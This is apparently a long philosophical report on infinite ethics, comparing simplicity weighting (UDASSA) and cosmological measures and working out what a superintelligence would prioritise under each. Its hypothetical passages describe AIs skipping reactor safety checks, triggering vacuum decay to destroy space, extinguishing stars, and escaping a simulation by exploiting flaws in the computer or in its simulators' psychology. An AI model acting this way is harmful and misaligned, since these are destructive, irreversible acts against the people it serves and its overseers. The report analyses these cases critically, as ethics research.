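Garrabrant denies being unfair to people in complicated worlds. He would like to weigh all worlds equally, but that has no clear meaning when there are infinitely many, and weighting by simplicity feels to him like the closest he can get. If someone proved an objective measure existed, he would use that instead. Benya points out that under this view, oddly, most people who act as if their world were simple are wrong, because most possible worlds that look simple from the inside are actually complicated. They act this way only because they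 care more about the few who are right.

Matolcsi accepts that the weights express caring but rejects Garrabrant's choice of simplicity, and treats how to divide one's concern as a moral question like any other. That seems the best way to deal with the worry about convenient worlds. Suppose an AI runs a nuclear reactor and cares only about worlds where reactors can't melt down. It would skip every safety check, and it would learn nothing from a meltdown, because it never gave that world any weight. If its weights are preferences rather than beliefs, we can't call them unreasonable, only bad. That is still a serious charge, since the people who live near the reactor could rightly say that the AI doesn't care what happens to them.

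## Weighting worlds and moments by simplicity

Garrabrant cares more about worlds with simple laws. That alone doesn't solve the problem of infinity, because one simple world can contain infinitely many people. UDASSA also weights the observer-moments inside each world. The shorter the program needed to describe a world and pick out an observer-moment in it, the more weight that moment gets. The name combines the "universal distribution", which turns program lengths into weights, with the "absolute self-selection assumption", under which you should reason as if your present moment had been picked at random from all observer-moments, using those weights.

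According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai first proposed the view on a mailing list, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. The programmer Hal Finney (2005) summarized it for the same list in *UD + ASSA*. By then Dai was losing faith in the view, and Dai (2007) began a two-part explanation of why in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*.

### Turning program lengths into weights

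Suppose a computer can run any possible program, and we write a program for it by tossing a coin for each bit. A given program of *ℓ* bits then comes up with probability 2^(−*ℓ*). In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney defines the weight of a pattern of information as the probability that a random program makes the computer print it. The pattern may be a universe or a moment of someone's experience. The shortest program usually contributes the most, so the weight is roughly

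2^(−*K*),

where *K* is the length of that program in bits. Ten extra bits divide the weight by about a thousand, and twenty divide it by about a million.

These weights can't add up to more than 1. Each program has to mark its own end, so no complete program can be the beginning of a longer one. Suppose the only valid programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111. Any series of three coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, then begins with exactly one of them, and their probabilities are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. A language with more programs still has to divide a total of at most 1 among them.

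If no moment is better than *V* or worse than −*V*, the weighted sum of all values therefore lies between −*V* and *V*, even with infinitely many moments, and doesn't depend on the order in which we add them. Without the limit on value per moment, the sum could grow forever. For example, if moments with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on had values of 2, 4, 8 and so on, each would add 1 to the sum.

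UDASSA meets both conditions for avoiding presence-or-absence fanaticism. It gives nonzero weight to every moment that some program can pick out. Amounts matter too, because an exact copy of an experience gives programs another way to print it, and Finney accepts that copies count.

The limit on total weight also defends against Pascal's mugging. In Matolcsi's version, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to create a number of happy people too large to write in ordinary notation. On the additive view, even a tiny chance that this is true seems to outweigh anything else the money could buy. Under UDASSA, the combined weight of all those people can't exceed 1. The ice cream that five dollars would buy has some small share of the total weight, so the promise can't be better than the ice cream by a large enough factor to make up for how unlikely it is to be true.

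### The world and the place in it

Finney expects most of the weight of observers like us to come from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that finds the observer in it. If these parts take *ℓ*_world and *ℓ*_place bits, the weight is about

2^(−(*ℓ*_world + *ℓ*_place)).

Only the length of the program matters, not how much it generates. A program that generates a whole universe to get one experience can be shorter than one that lists the experience directly, because the list would have to contain every detail. Similarly, a short formula can generate an intricate fractal that would take far more space to store dot by dot.

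Weighting each planet only by the length of its universe's laws could give an infinite total, even if every universe were finite. Matolcsi points out that the number of planets could grow faster than the weights shrink. Suppose that for every *n* there is a universe with *n*-bit laws and 3^*n* planets. If each planet had the full weight of its universe, 2^(−*n*), that universe would add (3/2)^*n* to the total, making the total infinite.

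Now take a universe with 10^24 planets and suppose, for simplicity, that they have numbers. Since 2^80 is about 1.2 × 10^24, it takes 80 bits to say which planet we mean. We can pick out a single second of a single life in the same way:

| What we pick out | From how many | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A planet | 10^24 planets | 80 |
| A person on it | 10^10 people | 34 |
| A second of that person's life | about 3 × 10^9 seconds, or 100 years | 32 |
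| Total | | 146 |

The planet gets 2^(−80) of its universe's weight, or about 8 × 10^−25, and the second gets 2^(−146), or about 10^−44. An AI that chooses between plans for this planet can ignore both the 80 bits and the length of the laws, because they reduce the weight of everyone on it equally.

If there are infinitely many planets, the program also has to encode the length of the planet's number. One standard code takes 92 bits for a typical number near 10^24, so the planet's weight is about 4,000 times lower than before. With this code, the weight falls slightly faster than 1/*n* for planet number *n*, just fast enough to keep the total finite.

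Simplicity weighting treats dates the same way. If we count years from the big bang, naming this year takes 34 bits and naming a year a trillion years from now takes 40, so the later year still gets about 1/64 of this year's weight. Under the scale-factor cutoff, it would get about 10^-74 of this year's weight.

Some numbers, however, have much shorter descriptions than others. Planet number 10^24 needs only a short program, something like "1 followed by 24 zeros", while its neighbours need nearly the full 92 bits. The planet therefore gets far more weight than its neighbours, for no reason its inhabitants would recognise.

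### Programs that describe distributions

Matolcsi worried that UDASSA treats true randomness as nearly impossible. Suppose physicists record a million quantum coin tosses. In the many-worlds interpretation, every sequence of results occurs in some branch. Picking out a typical branch takes about a million bits, because a random sequence has no shorter description. Far fewer bits are needed for a branch where the results look random but a short program could generate them. Under UDASSA, we should therefore expect a hidden pattern in our own results. Nobody can rule that out, but it is strange to be confident of it. The same problem arises for any constant of nature whose endless digits follow no rule.

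The remedy is to let each program describe a probability distribution over moments instead of a single moment. The weight of a moment *m* becomes

Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*D*)) × *P*_*D*(*m*),

where the sum runs over all distributions *D* that a program can describe, *ℓ*(*D*) is the length of that program, and *P*_*D*(*m*) is the probability that *D* gives to *m*. "Pick a branch by the usual quantum rule" is a short program. Each branch gets very little of its weight, but nearly all of that weight goes to branches without a pattern. "Every toss lands heads" is also short, so if a million heads did turn up, we could still conclude that the coin was unfair.

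This fixes less than it seems to, because Finney's definition already adds up all the programs that print a pattern. There are 2^1,000,000 sequences of a million tosses. If a program can print each one by quoting it after a 100-bit instruction, these programs' weights add up to 2^(−100), which is no less than a patterned sequence with a 100-bit program would get. Christiano made a similar point about random processes in 2011. The main advantage of using distributions is that they make this clear.

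### Finding a Boltzmann brain

Matolcsi first thought that UDASSA made Boltzmann brains irrelevant. A program that picks one out has to specify where and when it forms, and the late universe is almost entirely empty. At the rate that De Simone and colleagues give for a one-kilogram brain, there is about one brain for every e^(10^69) places and times where one could form. Specifying one therefore takes more than 10^69 bits, compared with 146 bits for the human second in the table. Even all the brains together get little weight, because nearly all the weight that goes to the late universe goes to empty space.

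A commenter found a much shorter description. The program can first pick out an ordinary person and then run an extra instruction such as "now find the first copy of this brain in the late universe". The program doesn't need to contain the date, because the computer finds the copy by searching. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the copy has 2^(−20), or about a millionth, of the original's weight. Matolcsi accepted the correction.

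Part of the argument still holds, because the description of a copy contains the description of the original and is therefore always longer. Specifying "the second copy" or "the millionth copy" takes additional bits, so the total weight of all the copies stays small even if there are infinitely many. You should therefore still expect to be the ordinary version of yourself. Another commenter added that someone who can't achieve anything as a Boltzmann brain may as well act as if they weren't one. This is easier to defend when the chance of being one is a millionth than when it is nearly 1.

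But a millionth is far more weight than a brain in the far future gets under the scale-factor cutoff. Under UDASSA, an AI that could prevent Boltzmann brains by destroying space would have much more reason to think about them.

The argument also covers only brains that duplicate an ordinary person. "The first brain to form after the last star dies" is a short description too, and that brain might outweigh any particular human whose address takes 146 bits. The 20 bits also depend on the programming language. The commenter who found the shorter description noted that some languages could search the late universe by default, so a program would need extra bits to avoid it. No later observation would correct for the choice of language, since the copy and the original have the same experiences.

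Matolcsi also applies the version with distributions. Some distributions with short programs cover only the first 100 billion years, when nearly all observers are ordinary, while others cover an enormously longer time and include many Boltzmann brains. If the programs covering the longer time sample places and times, they again give almost all their weight to empty space, but if they sample only conscious moments, they give almost all of it to Boltzmann brains.

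Matolcsi argues that even then, our orderly experience is overwhelming evidence that we aren't Boltzmann brains. Like Page's version, this argument doesn't cover Boltzmann brains in exactly our state of mind, and it gives us no reason to care less about other Boltzmann brains.

### Which programming language?

A program that takes a thousand bits in one language may take ten in another. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi imagines a language where the world with Bigfoot in the next room is simple, because the language has a built-in command for the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing there.

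Defenders reply that any general language can imitate any other using a translator. If the translator takes *c* bits, switching languages can't reduce any weight by more than a factor of 2^*c*. LessWrong's *UDASSA* page states a similar limit for any rival way of sampling observers, and that limit depends only on how complicated the rival is. For prediction, enough evidence overcomes such a factor, because someone who gives too much weight to a false hypothesis, such as Bigfoot being in the next room, will keep seeing its predictions fail.

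Carlsmith isn't reassured that the error is finite, since a finite error can still be very large. Finiteness is even less reassuring when the weights measure value. Two superintelligences whose languages have a 100-bit translator between them may disagree by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, about the weight of the same life. They can't settle the disagreement by observation, because no observation shows how much a life should count.

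Allowing only natural, simple languages would be circular, because deciding which languages are simple requires the standard of simplicity that the language was supposed to provide. People who interpret the weights as preferences, as Garrabrant does, can treat the choice of language as one more preference. This is consistent, but it means giving up the hope that simplicity would supply a rule everyone has reason to accept.

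Whatever the language, UDASSA also gives zero weight to a world that no program can describe, such as one with a halting oracle, a device that can always tell whether a given program will ever stop. Mathematicians have proved that no program can do this. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, argued that unless we are absolutely certain that halting oracles can't exist, we shouldn't build a theory of everything on a rule that excludes them.

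Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, warned that people might program the view into an AI. The AI could then never accept that anything uncomputable exists, no matter what it saw. If it also used the weights as moral weights, it would not care at all about people in uncomputable worlds. Carlsmith suggests applying the universal distribution only to the credence we give to computable worlds, which leaves open how to weigh uncomputable ones.

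### People who are hard to describe

Carlsmith's main objection is that people with identical experiences get very different weights. Suppose a million copies of a man called Joe are each in a white room with a numbered door, and the shortest way to pick one out is to write his room number in binary. In Carlsmith's version, programs use three symbols instead of two, so each extra digit divides the weight by three. The number 10 is 1010 in binary, three digits longer than 1, so the Joe in room 1 counts 27 times as much as the Joe in room 10.

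These weights also lead to bad bets. Someone wakes up once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. Room 1 gets 75% of the weight and room 2 gets 25%. A bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then has an expected gain of

0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5.

But anyone who accepts it at both wakings is certain to lose $40 overall. Treating the weights as degrees of caring instead of belief is no better, because one might then give the Joe in room 1 a lollipop rather than save the arm of the Joe in room 100. Carlsmith regards this as a form of prejudice.

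Defenders can say that the shortest programs won't use door numbers, and that the true differences in weight may be much smaller. Carlsmith doubts this, since a single extra symbol already makes a large difference. But if there are infinitely many Joes, any measure that gives each of them some weight has to weight them unequally. Carlsmith acknowledges this as the best reason to put up with the view. That reason doesn't justify unequal weights for two wakings in a finite world, where both could easily be counted equally.

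A commenter under *On infinite ethics* defends caring about the total simplicity of good and bad experiences instead of their number. Suppose an act has a 1% chance of causing harm, and we divide the harmful outcomes by how many times someone tosses a coin before it lands heads. There are now infinitely many harmful outcomes, but the risk is still 1%. The commenter thinks the line between one person and another may be just as much a matter of choice. This is a good answer if people's weights work like probabilities. But at most one of the possible outcomes will happen, while all the people exist.

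UDASSA's implications are also hard to work out, because nobody knows which descriptions are shortest. Carlsmith imagines a row of ten people in prime-numbered rooms, whose hats get larger along the row, with a singing pigeon on every second hat. The shortest program might pick someone out by room, hat or pigeon, and each method would give the ten people different weights. Weighting them equally is sensible when we don't know which program is shortest, but we could have done that without UDASSA.

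Christiano's favourite application has the same problem. In it, a computer two atoms thick runs a simulated mind and is then split into two computers, each one atom thick and running the same mind. If programs find a mind by pointing to a layer of atoms, there are two equally long descriptions both before and after the split. The total weight therefore doesn't change, and we needn't ask when a second mind appears.

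But the thick computer then counts double. Dai asked whether someone living on it would really be indifferent between moving to a thin computer, which they wouldn't notice, and a coin toss that decides whether they survive. Another commenter suggested that a program could follow the working computer over time instead of pointing to its atoms, in which case thinning the computer would hardly matter. So the result that Christiano liked depends on an assumption about which programs are shortest.

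### The obelisk race

The limit on how much an agent can change the world's value assumes that the agent can't change the weights. Under UDASSA, the agent can change them by making its own location easier to describe.

Matolcsi, developing a comment by two other researchers, imagines a civilisation that builds the biggest golden obelisk in the universe. A program can then find the civilisation's planet by looking for the biggest obelisk. If describing the planet this way takes 40 bits instead of the usual 80, everyone on it has 2^40, or about a trillion, times as much weight as before. A party for a thousand people around the obelisk then counts for as much as one for a quadrillion people on ordinary planets. Other civilisations have the same incentive, so they build bigger obelisks.

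At first the race might do some good, because it moves weight from lifeless rocks to inhabited planets. After that, civilisations only take weight from each other, and the resources they use are wasted. Matolcsi's obelisk is a joke, and he expects a real race to use something that is simple to describe but takes a lot of resources to produce, such as very late digits of π. Christiano accepted in 2011 that UDASSA gives extra weight to observers near very easily specified landmarks, though he pointed out that even "supermassive black hole" takes a fair number of bits to define.

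Civilisations might avoid the race by agreeing not to build obelisks, or by pooling their resources to build one. Those that can't communicate might still cooperate if each can work out that the others reason as it does. Matolcsi still expects some to defect and a significant share of resources to go into obelisks.

A different proposal, from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to penalise programs that take a long time to run. As Matolcsi understands it, each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty. Aliens who lived six billion years after the big bang would then have about a one-bit advantage over us, which a slightly better landmark could offset. A commenter objected that finding the biggest obelisk of all time requires running the universe very far into the future. The objection has some merit, because the penalty for a search that covers 10^24 years would be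 about 46 bits larger than for one that stops today, enough to cancel the 40-bit gain in the example. But a program could instead look for the biggest obelisk in the first 20 billion years, and specifying that limit would add only a few bits.

The race is especially awkward for anyone who thinks the weights are physical facts, because people would become more real when someone piled up gold near them. Nobody could check this. Matolcsi notes that if one side of a room had much less of this reality than the other, a person walking across it would notice nothing.

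### Writing a better world into existence

Another trick raises the weight of a whole world. Suppose our universe has very simple laws but will eventually run out of usable energy. Mathematicians design a better world with unlimited time and resources, and people add scans of their own brains to the program that describes it. De Simone and colleagues estimate that a single brain takes about 10^16 bits to describe, so this world has a negligible weight of at most about 2^(−10^16). Nobody can run the program either, because our universe would run out of energy first.

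So they cover whole galaxies with printed copies of the text, until a short program can find the new world by generating our universe, looking up its most common text and running that. If the last two steps take 60 bits, the new world has 2^(−60) of our universe's weight, and its immortal inhabitants count for vastly more than before. Matolcsi, who adapts the idea from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, finds it very silly. By the same reasoning, printing the program for a world of endless torture would be a terrible crime even if no computer ever ran it.

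Penalising long running times doesn't help here, because a program that has generated our universe up to the time of printing needs little more computation to reach the first happy moments in the new world. Describing distributions instead of single moments doesn't help either, because a short description still brings a large share of the weight.

A determined defender could accept the result. If every world that a program can describe already exists to some degree, raising that degree is no stranger than the rest of the theory. But the printed text looks like a label for the new world, and most people would want a reason why a label should affect how much the world's inhabitants matter.

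Matolcsi answers both tricks by treating the weights as how much we care, and refusing to care more about people because of an obelisk or a printed text. In *an attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he argues that any formally defined weighting will be open to such tricks, so some judgement is unavoidable, and he prefers to spread his concern over many weightings. He also suspects that simplicity appeals to us mainly because simple theories have worked so well in physics. That record is a good reason to expect simple laws, but not to care more about the people who live under them.

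A person can recognise the obelisk as cheating and ignore it, but an AI that follows the formula alone would treat it as a good use of resources. Its programmers can't list every such trick in advance, especially if the AI is better than they are at finding short descriptions.

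## What a superintelligence would put first under each measure

This section treats physicists' measures as moral weights and works out which plan a superintelligence would prefer under each. The comparison is original to this report. Physicists do not propose their measures as guides to what an AI should do.

The superintelligence has a limited stock of matter and energy, which it can use to improve the lives of people alive now, settle distant galaxies before cosmic expansion puts them out of reach, store energy for the far future, create kinds of experience that exist nowhere else, start new universes if physics allows, or cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does.

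### What a good year is worth later or elsewhere

Suppose the AI can give someone one good year. The table compares the value of that year at other times and places with its value here and now.

| Weighting | One second later | Ten billion years later | A trillion years later | Beyond our horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper time | e^(−10^37) | e^(−3 × 10^54) | e^(−3 × 10^56) | 1 |
| Scale factor | 1 | 0.15 | 10^−74 | 1 |
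| Causal patch | 1 | 0.17 | 2 × 10^−10 | 0 in our patch, 1 averaged over many patches |
| Equal weight per volume | no ratio (0/0) | no ratio (0/0) | no ratio (0/0) | no ratio (0/0) |
| Simplicity | 1 | 0.6 | about 1/73 | depends on the shortest description |
| No measure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scale-factor row uses the average expansion of the universe, and the causal-patch row assumes that the person lives in our own group of galaxies. "Equal weight per volume" means averaging over all of space and time, so any finite stretch of either, including the year here and now, has zero weight. The simplicity row assumes a program that counts years from the big bang, without rounding to whole bits. The last row compares only what differs between two plans and counts every difference fully. In the last column, the year comes as long after its local big bang as ours does.

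### A lone agent can count for nothing

These ratios don't show a problem with the first two measures, the proper-time and scale-factor cutoffs, which is that they give any single superintelligence zero weight. Guth and Vanchurin point out that as the cutoff moves outward without limit, only the late universe affects the result. Changing everything before any given date would leave the limit the same, and a superintelligence acts at only one place and time. These measures weight *kinds* of event, and no single event changes how common its kind is.

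The AI can use the ratios only if it chooses on behalf of all its copies. New pockets keep forming, and in a fixed share of them an AI with the same program faces the same choice. If all these AIs help people at once, nearly all the resulting good years fall before the cutoff. If they all wait, more of those years fall after the cutoff and go uncounted. The discount comes entirely from this difference. An AI that follows causal decision theory counts only the effects of its own act, so these two measures would give it no reason to prefer one act to another.

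Guth and Vanchurin compare the discount to an interest rate. If a bet pays out at different times depending on who wins, it breaks even when money earns interest at the multiverse's expansion rate. They imagine a bank that pays exactly this rate. The number of depositors grows just as fast, so each year there are enough new depositors to pay back the old ones with interest. On Earth this would be a Ponzi scheme, but in an endlessly growing multiverse the bank never runs out of money.

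The causal patch is different because a patch is finite. A single agent inside it has a small but real share of the total.

### Proper time: whatever can begin soonest

Under the proper-time cutoff, an AI that delays its plan by a nanosecond divides the plan's value by e^(10^28), a number with more than 4 × 10^27 digits. Nothing can make up for that loss, because any realistic count of the lives the AI could create has at most a few hundred digits.

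The AI would therefore choose whatever good could begin soonest, no matter how small it was or what followed. It would give a faint pleasure to a simulated mind that was already running before it cured every disease, if the cure took a minute to deliver. It wouldn't stop to work out which plan was best, because the delay would outweigh the benefit of finding a better one.

The same holds for pain. Postponing someone's agony by one second would be almost as good as preventing it, so the AI would gain little by sedating a hospital's patients for longer than a second. The number of people who benefit still matters under this measure, but only when the AI compares plans that take effect at the same instant.

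### Scale factor: settle, but don't save

Under the scale-factor cutoff, a good year loses about a fifth of its value for every billion years it is delayed. That loss is slow enough that a superintelligence would still put settling distant galaxies first by a wide margin.

The region inside our horizon contains about five billion times as much matter as our own group of galaxies. If the AI's probes maintain half the speed of light, in ten billion years they can reach about 1% of that region's volume, which contains some 55 million times as much matter as our group. A good year at that time has 0.15 of its present value, so even if nobody lived there until then, this matter would be worth over eight million times as much as our own group's matter today.

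Each year of delay reduces the total by only about one part in 2.5 billion, because it puts about one more group's worth of matter out of reach and lowers the weight of everything else by about one part in five billion. The AI should therefore accept a two-year delay if the delay makes the whole project one part in a billion more likely to succeed.

In *an attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi also favours settlement, though without a cutoff. He cares about the average over many worlds, including other quantum branches. If good civilisations stay at home while cruel ones spread, cruel ones will fill nearly all of the inhabited universe. But he gives Earth some extra weight, so he would choose the certain survival of life on Earth over a one-in-a-million chance of settling the universe.

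Storing energy has a real advantage, at least for minds that run on computers. The least energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the temperature of empty space falls as space expands. If lengths grow by a factor *a* while the AI waits, the same energy can pay for up to *a* times as much thinking. But the weight falls as 1/*a*³, so the value of the stored energy changes by a factor of

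*a* × 1/*a*³ = 1/*a*².

By the time lengths have doubled, the same energy supports twice as much thinking, but each unit of thinking has an eighth of the weight, so the energy is worth a quarter as much. Under this measure, the AI should never save energy merely because the universe will be colder later.

This depends on using the average expansion. If events inside a galaxy keep the weight they had when the galaxy began to form, as the literal rule for collapsed regions implies, waiting does not reduce their weight. Space will eventually cool from 2.7 kelvin to the temperature of the horizon, 2.3 × 10^−30 kelvin, and a unit of energy could then support up to 10^30 times as much thinking. Whether the AI should use its energy now or save it for a trillion years would therefore depend on how the clock is defined inside galaxies.

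### Causal patch: save energy and stay together

The causal patch also favours hoarding, because the weight of events in our own group of galaxies stops falling after about 130 billion years. By then each good year has lost a factor of five billion, and the colder universe has made up for only a small part of the loss. After about 400 billion years, the gain from cooling catches up. After 1.2 trillion years, when space has cooled almost as far as it can, stored energy is worth up to

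10^30 × 2 × 10^−10 = 2 × 10^20

times as much as energy used today. This is the best case, since it assumes that the stores don't leak, that our vacuum doesn't decay and that the group holds together.

Settlement would still help, but lone outposts would be nearly worthless. After a trillion years, a probe drifting alone has only 10^−74 of its present weight. A superintelligence would do better to pull galaxies together before expansion separates them. If ten equal groups merge, each event in them stays in the patches of ten times as many worldlines, so it has ten times the weight it would have if the groups stayed apart.

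An AI that used this measure would want to put out the stars, or at least stop them from wasting fuel, and might delay nearly all births by hundreds of billions of years. The measure also supports some immediate help for people alive now, but only where that help uses very little energy.

### Equal weight per volume: nothing, or the end of space

No finite region has any weight under a measure that weights equal volumes equally, even though this seems the fairest rule. Counted together, the AI's copies would have some weight in an average over all of space at a single date. Averaging over time as well may reduce that weight to zero, because the copies live only in the era when stars burn, and the empty future after it may last forever.

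Boltzmann brains would still count in the average, because they keep forming throughout that future. However rare they are, their welfare would outweigh everyone else's. The AI and its copies could do something useful only by changing the empty future itself, most obviously by triggering vacuum decay. If the AI could not affect the brains, it would have no reason to do anything. If it could, and thought that they experienced more suffering than enjoyment, its first priority would be to destroy space.

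### Simplicity: good lives that are easy to find

Under simplicity weighting, a year's weight is roughly inversely proportional to the age of the universe. This decline is gradual enough that the far future can count for a great deal, but how much depends on how the shortest program locates a person.

If the measure locates each moment by place and date, total weight grows as more people live in more places and at more dates. After 1.2 trillion years, each moment has about 1/90 of the weight it would have now, but the same energy supports up to 10^30 times as many moments, so storing energy is far better than using it now. Using it now could be better only if a landmark made present moments easier to locate. Picking out one second of an ordinary human life takes about 146 bits, and the landmark would have to save about 93 of them. That is a large saving, though Matolcsi thinks the planet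 where a civilisation began is probably easier to describe than the planets it settles later.

If the program instead finds a planet and then picks a person from a numbered list, doubling the population adds one bit to the program and halves each person's weight, so a crowded planet counts for no more than a nearly empty one. The AI should therefore care about how good lives are and hardly at all about how many there are. It should also try to have some good lives in every era, because each doubling of the universe's age has about the same total weight.

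Nobody knows which of these programs is shorter, but either way the AI would have a reason to move good lives next to simple landmarks, and so to join something like the obelisk race. *PSA*, a post on rival ways of weighting all possible worlds, lists it as a significant drawback of this view that we would care more about people who are easier to find.

### No measure: three different priorities

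Without a measure, the AI's priority depends on what it thinks it can affect. If it is certain that its influence is finite, it can compare plans by adding up the differences between their outcomes, and a good year counts the same whenever it comes. It should then settle as many galaxies as possible, because matter that moves out of reach is lost for good. It should also store most of its energy until the universe is cold.

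If there is some chance of infinite influence, that chance outweighs any finite good. The AI would look for new universes, endless computation or anything else that might bring about infinite good, and it would neglect people alive now unless they could help.

The AI would put creating rare experiences first only if it counted which kinds of life exist and ignored how many lives of each kind there are. None of the measures in the table gives a kind of life extra weight for being rare, although simplicity weighting may favour a strange kind that is easy to describe.

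### Making new universes

Physicists have speculated that enough energy in a small enough space could start inflation again, creating a new universe that would soon lose contact with ours. *Infinity in Ethics*, an old list of questions from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on a huge scale, asks how much difference avoiding this would make if infinitely many universes already exist. It also asks how to compare the numbers of natural and artificial universes, and suggests that the measure problem may be relevant.

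Under the proper-time cutoff, an artificial universe that begins 14 billion years into a pocket's history has about e^(−4 × 10^54) times the weight of a natural one that begins when the pocket does. Under the scale-factor cutoff, a new universe gets the weight of the space that went into it, and a seed one millimetre across contains less than 10^−88 of the space inside our horizon.

A new universe that inflates forever would grow as fast as the rest of the multiverse, so unlike the effects of anything else the AI could do, it would keep a fixed share of the total however far out the cutoff moves. Creating or preventing one still wouldn't change the average. Eternal inflation settles into the same pattern wherever it begins, so the new universe would eventually contain the same mix of good and bad pockets as the old ones. The AI could change the average only by building a universe whose descendants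 stayed better than average forever, and it is hard to see how it could.

The causal patch measure gives almost no weight to a universe that has lost contact with ours, because that universe lies outside almost every patch. Under simplicity weighting, "the first universe made in a laboratory" might be a short description, which would give its inhabitants a lot of weight. But if the new universe has very simple laws, a short program already generates it, and building it adds little weight.

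Making universes in a lab is therefore the top priority only for an AI with no measure. Such an AI would also find it hardest to decide whether to make one, because a universe with infinitely many good and bad lives has no definite total value.

### Bigger universes and distant partners

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai looks for something more valuable than filling our universe with good lives. Much richer universes may exist, some with computers that simulate ours. A superintelligence could spend part of its resources searching for these universes by calculation. It might escape the simulation by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or the simulators might let it out from kindness or because they want company. It might also affect a richer universe without leaving ours, if someone there makes decisions by working out what we would do.

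Dai isn't sure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging. He suggests only that we reach a position where we can find out what we should do, not that we act on the idea now. No experiment could show that an AI was wrong about such matters, so he wants AIs whose philosophical ability keeps up with their other abilities and that can correct their users' errors.

How much a richer universe is worth depends heavily on the weighting. An AI that adds up lives without a measure would give up everything in our universe for a small chance of influence in a richer one. If the weights add up to 1, the gain is limited. For example, if our universe has 1% of the total weight, the rest can be worth at most 99 times as much, however many lives it holds. A gain of that size could still be a good reason to look elsewhere, especially since most of the weight in our universe may belong to empty space that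 nobody can fill. The physicists' cutoffs don't help with weighting different universes, because they compare only regions within one inflating universe.

Dai also mentions an idea that doesn't require leaving our universe. An agent who cares about enormous numbers of lives would have agreed, before knowing which universe it was in, to give up influence in small universes for influence in large ones, so it might act as if it had made this deal. People call this kind of bargain acausal trade because the partners never communicate. Each keeps its side only because it can work out that the other would do the same.

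Suppose our AI wants varied lives and an AI in another pocket universe wants long ones. With its own resources, each can produce either one unit of what it wants or three units of what the other wants. Both get three units if each serves the other, but only one if each serves itself.

The measure sets the weight *w* that our AI gives the other pocket relative to its own. The bargain is worth 3*w* to the AI for each unit it gives up, so it should agree only if *w* is more than 1/3. Under the scale-factor cutoff, this allows the partner to act up to about 5.6 billion years later in its pocket's history than we do in ours. Under proper time, the limit is only about 10^−37 seconds. If only our own causal patch counts, *w* is zero for a partner beyond the horizon.

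Cooperation of this kind changes little about what the AI should do first. Matolcsi expects that the AI will usually still do what already seemed best, with some extra kindness towards beings who have different values. He also expects an AI with more galaxies to have more to trade, which is another reason to settle them. Cooperation between exact copies is much more important, because without it the AI has no weight under the proper-time and scale-factor cutoffs.

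### Which weightings pass the test

To avoid presence-or-absence fanaticism, a weighting has to make amounts matter and give some weight to what the agent can affect.

| Weighting | What comes first | Does a lone agent have weight? | Do Boltzmann brains dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper time | The quickest good | No, only with its copies | No, but Boltzmann babies do |
| Scale factor | Settling galaxies and using energy early | No, only with its copies | Not if vacua decay fast enough |
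| Causal patch | Storing energy in galaxies that stay together | Yes | Not if vacua decay fast enough |
| Equal weight per volume | Nothing, or destroying space | No | Yes, if the vacuum lasts forever |
| Simplicity | Storing energy, or good lives near landmarks | Yes | Probably not, but it depends on the programming language |
| No measure, finite influence | Settling galaxies, then storing energy | Yes | No |
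| No measure, possibly infinite influence | New universes or endless futures | Yes | Possibly, if the AI can destroy space |
| Presence only | Rare experiences | Only if some kinds are missing | No, each kind counts once |

The causal patch and simplicity weighting pass both parts of the test. The scale-factor cutoff passes if the AI's copies act together. Proper time also passes under that condition, but it makes the AI so impatient that this is no improvement. Equal weight per volume leads to paralysis. Simplicity weighting passes but rewards tricks, so a weighting can avoid this form of fanaticism and still be a bad guide.

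The condition on Boltzmann brains is hard to meet. Linde and Noorbala point out that if each unexplored vacuum had a 50% chance of decaying fast enough, the chance that all of them did would be practically zero.

Even if some vacua fail, that matters less for the AI's choices than for physicists' predictions. The AI can't help brains in other vacua, so their weight reduces the share of the total it can affect but doesn't change which plan is best. Only brains in our own vacuum could change that. If our vacuum decays at even the slowest rate De Simone and colleagues estimate, then under the scale-factor cutoff these brains have about e^(−10^69) of the weight of ordinary observers.

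More troublingly, measures whose weights add up to 1 reward dilution. Matolcsi considers someone who cares only about reducing suffering. If terrible civilisations have filled other branches of the universe, filling ours with people who suffer less would improve the average over all living beings without helping any of the victims. Matolcsi calls this his theory's weirdest conclusion. Averaging over space instead of living beings avoids it, but gives most of the weight to places where nobody lives.

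### Is the discount only an artefact?

The most important objection is that a cutoff is a device for counting, so a discount that comes from it gives no reason to care less about anyone. Guth and Vanchurin compare this to counting whole numbers up to some limit *N*. Half of them are too large to double without passing *N*, however large *N* is, yet every whole number can be doubled. Similarly, the cutoff always falls between some people's 39th and 40th birthdays, but Guth and Vanchurin hold that those people will still turn 40.

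Their story about the Higgs particle shows what goes wrong when we treat the discount as more than this. Suppose the particle is equally likely to have either of two masses, and someone hopes for the first. He arranges to sleep through the measurement and asks a friend to wake him after a minute if the result is the one he wants and after an hour if it isn't. If the multiverse grows a lot in that hour, a cutoff implies that he should be confident of good news when he wakes. But two hours after the measurement, the chances are even again. He hasn't affected the particle and has only arranged to be awake sooner if the news is good. Similarly, patients still suffer if an AI postpones their pain to reduce the pain's weight.

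*Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* explains the sleepers' odds by what they would see around them. Short sleepers seem more common because most long sleepers have already left the horizon, but leaving the horizon doesn't make people matter less.

Bousso and colleagues would reply that the interrupted lives may be real, because eternal inflation offers no complete count to check them against. They compare two growing civilisations. In one, births stop on a certain date but everyone alive lives out a normal life. In the other, a comet kills everyone on that date. If we could see only what happened before that date, the two would look the same. They calculate that time will end, on average, about five billion years from now.

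They also point out that the discount matters in physics, because the causal patch predicts the cosmological constant well only if it gives less weight to observers who live much later than us.

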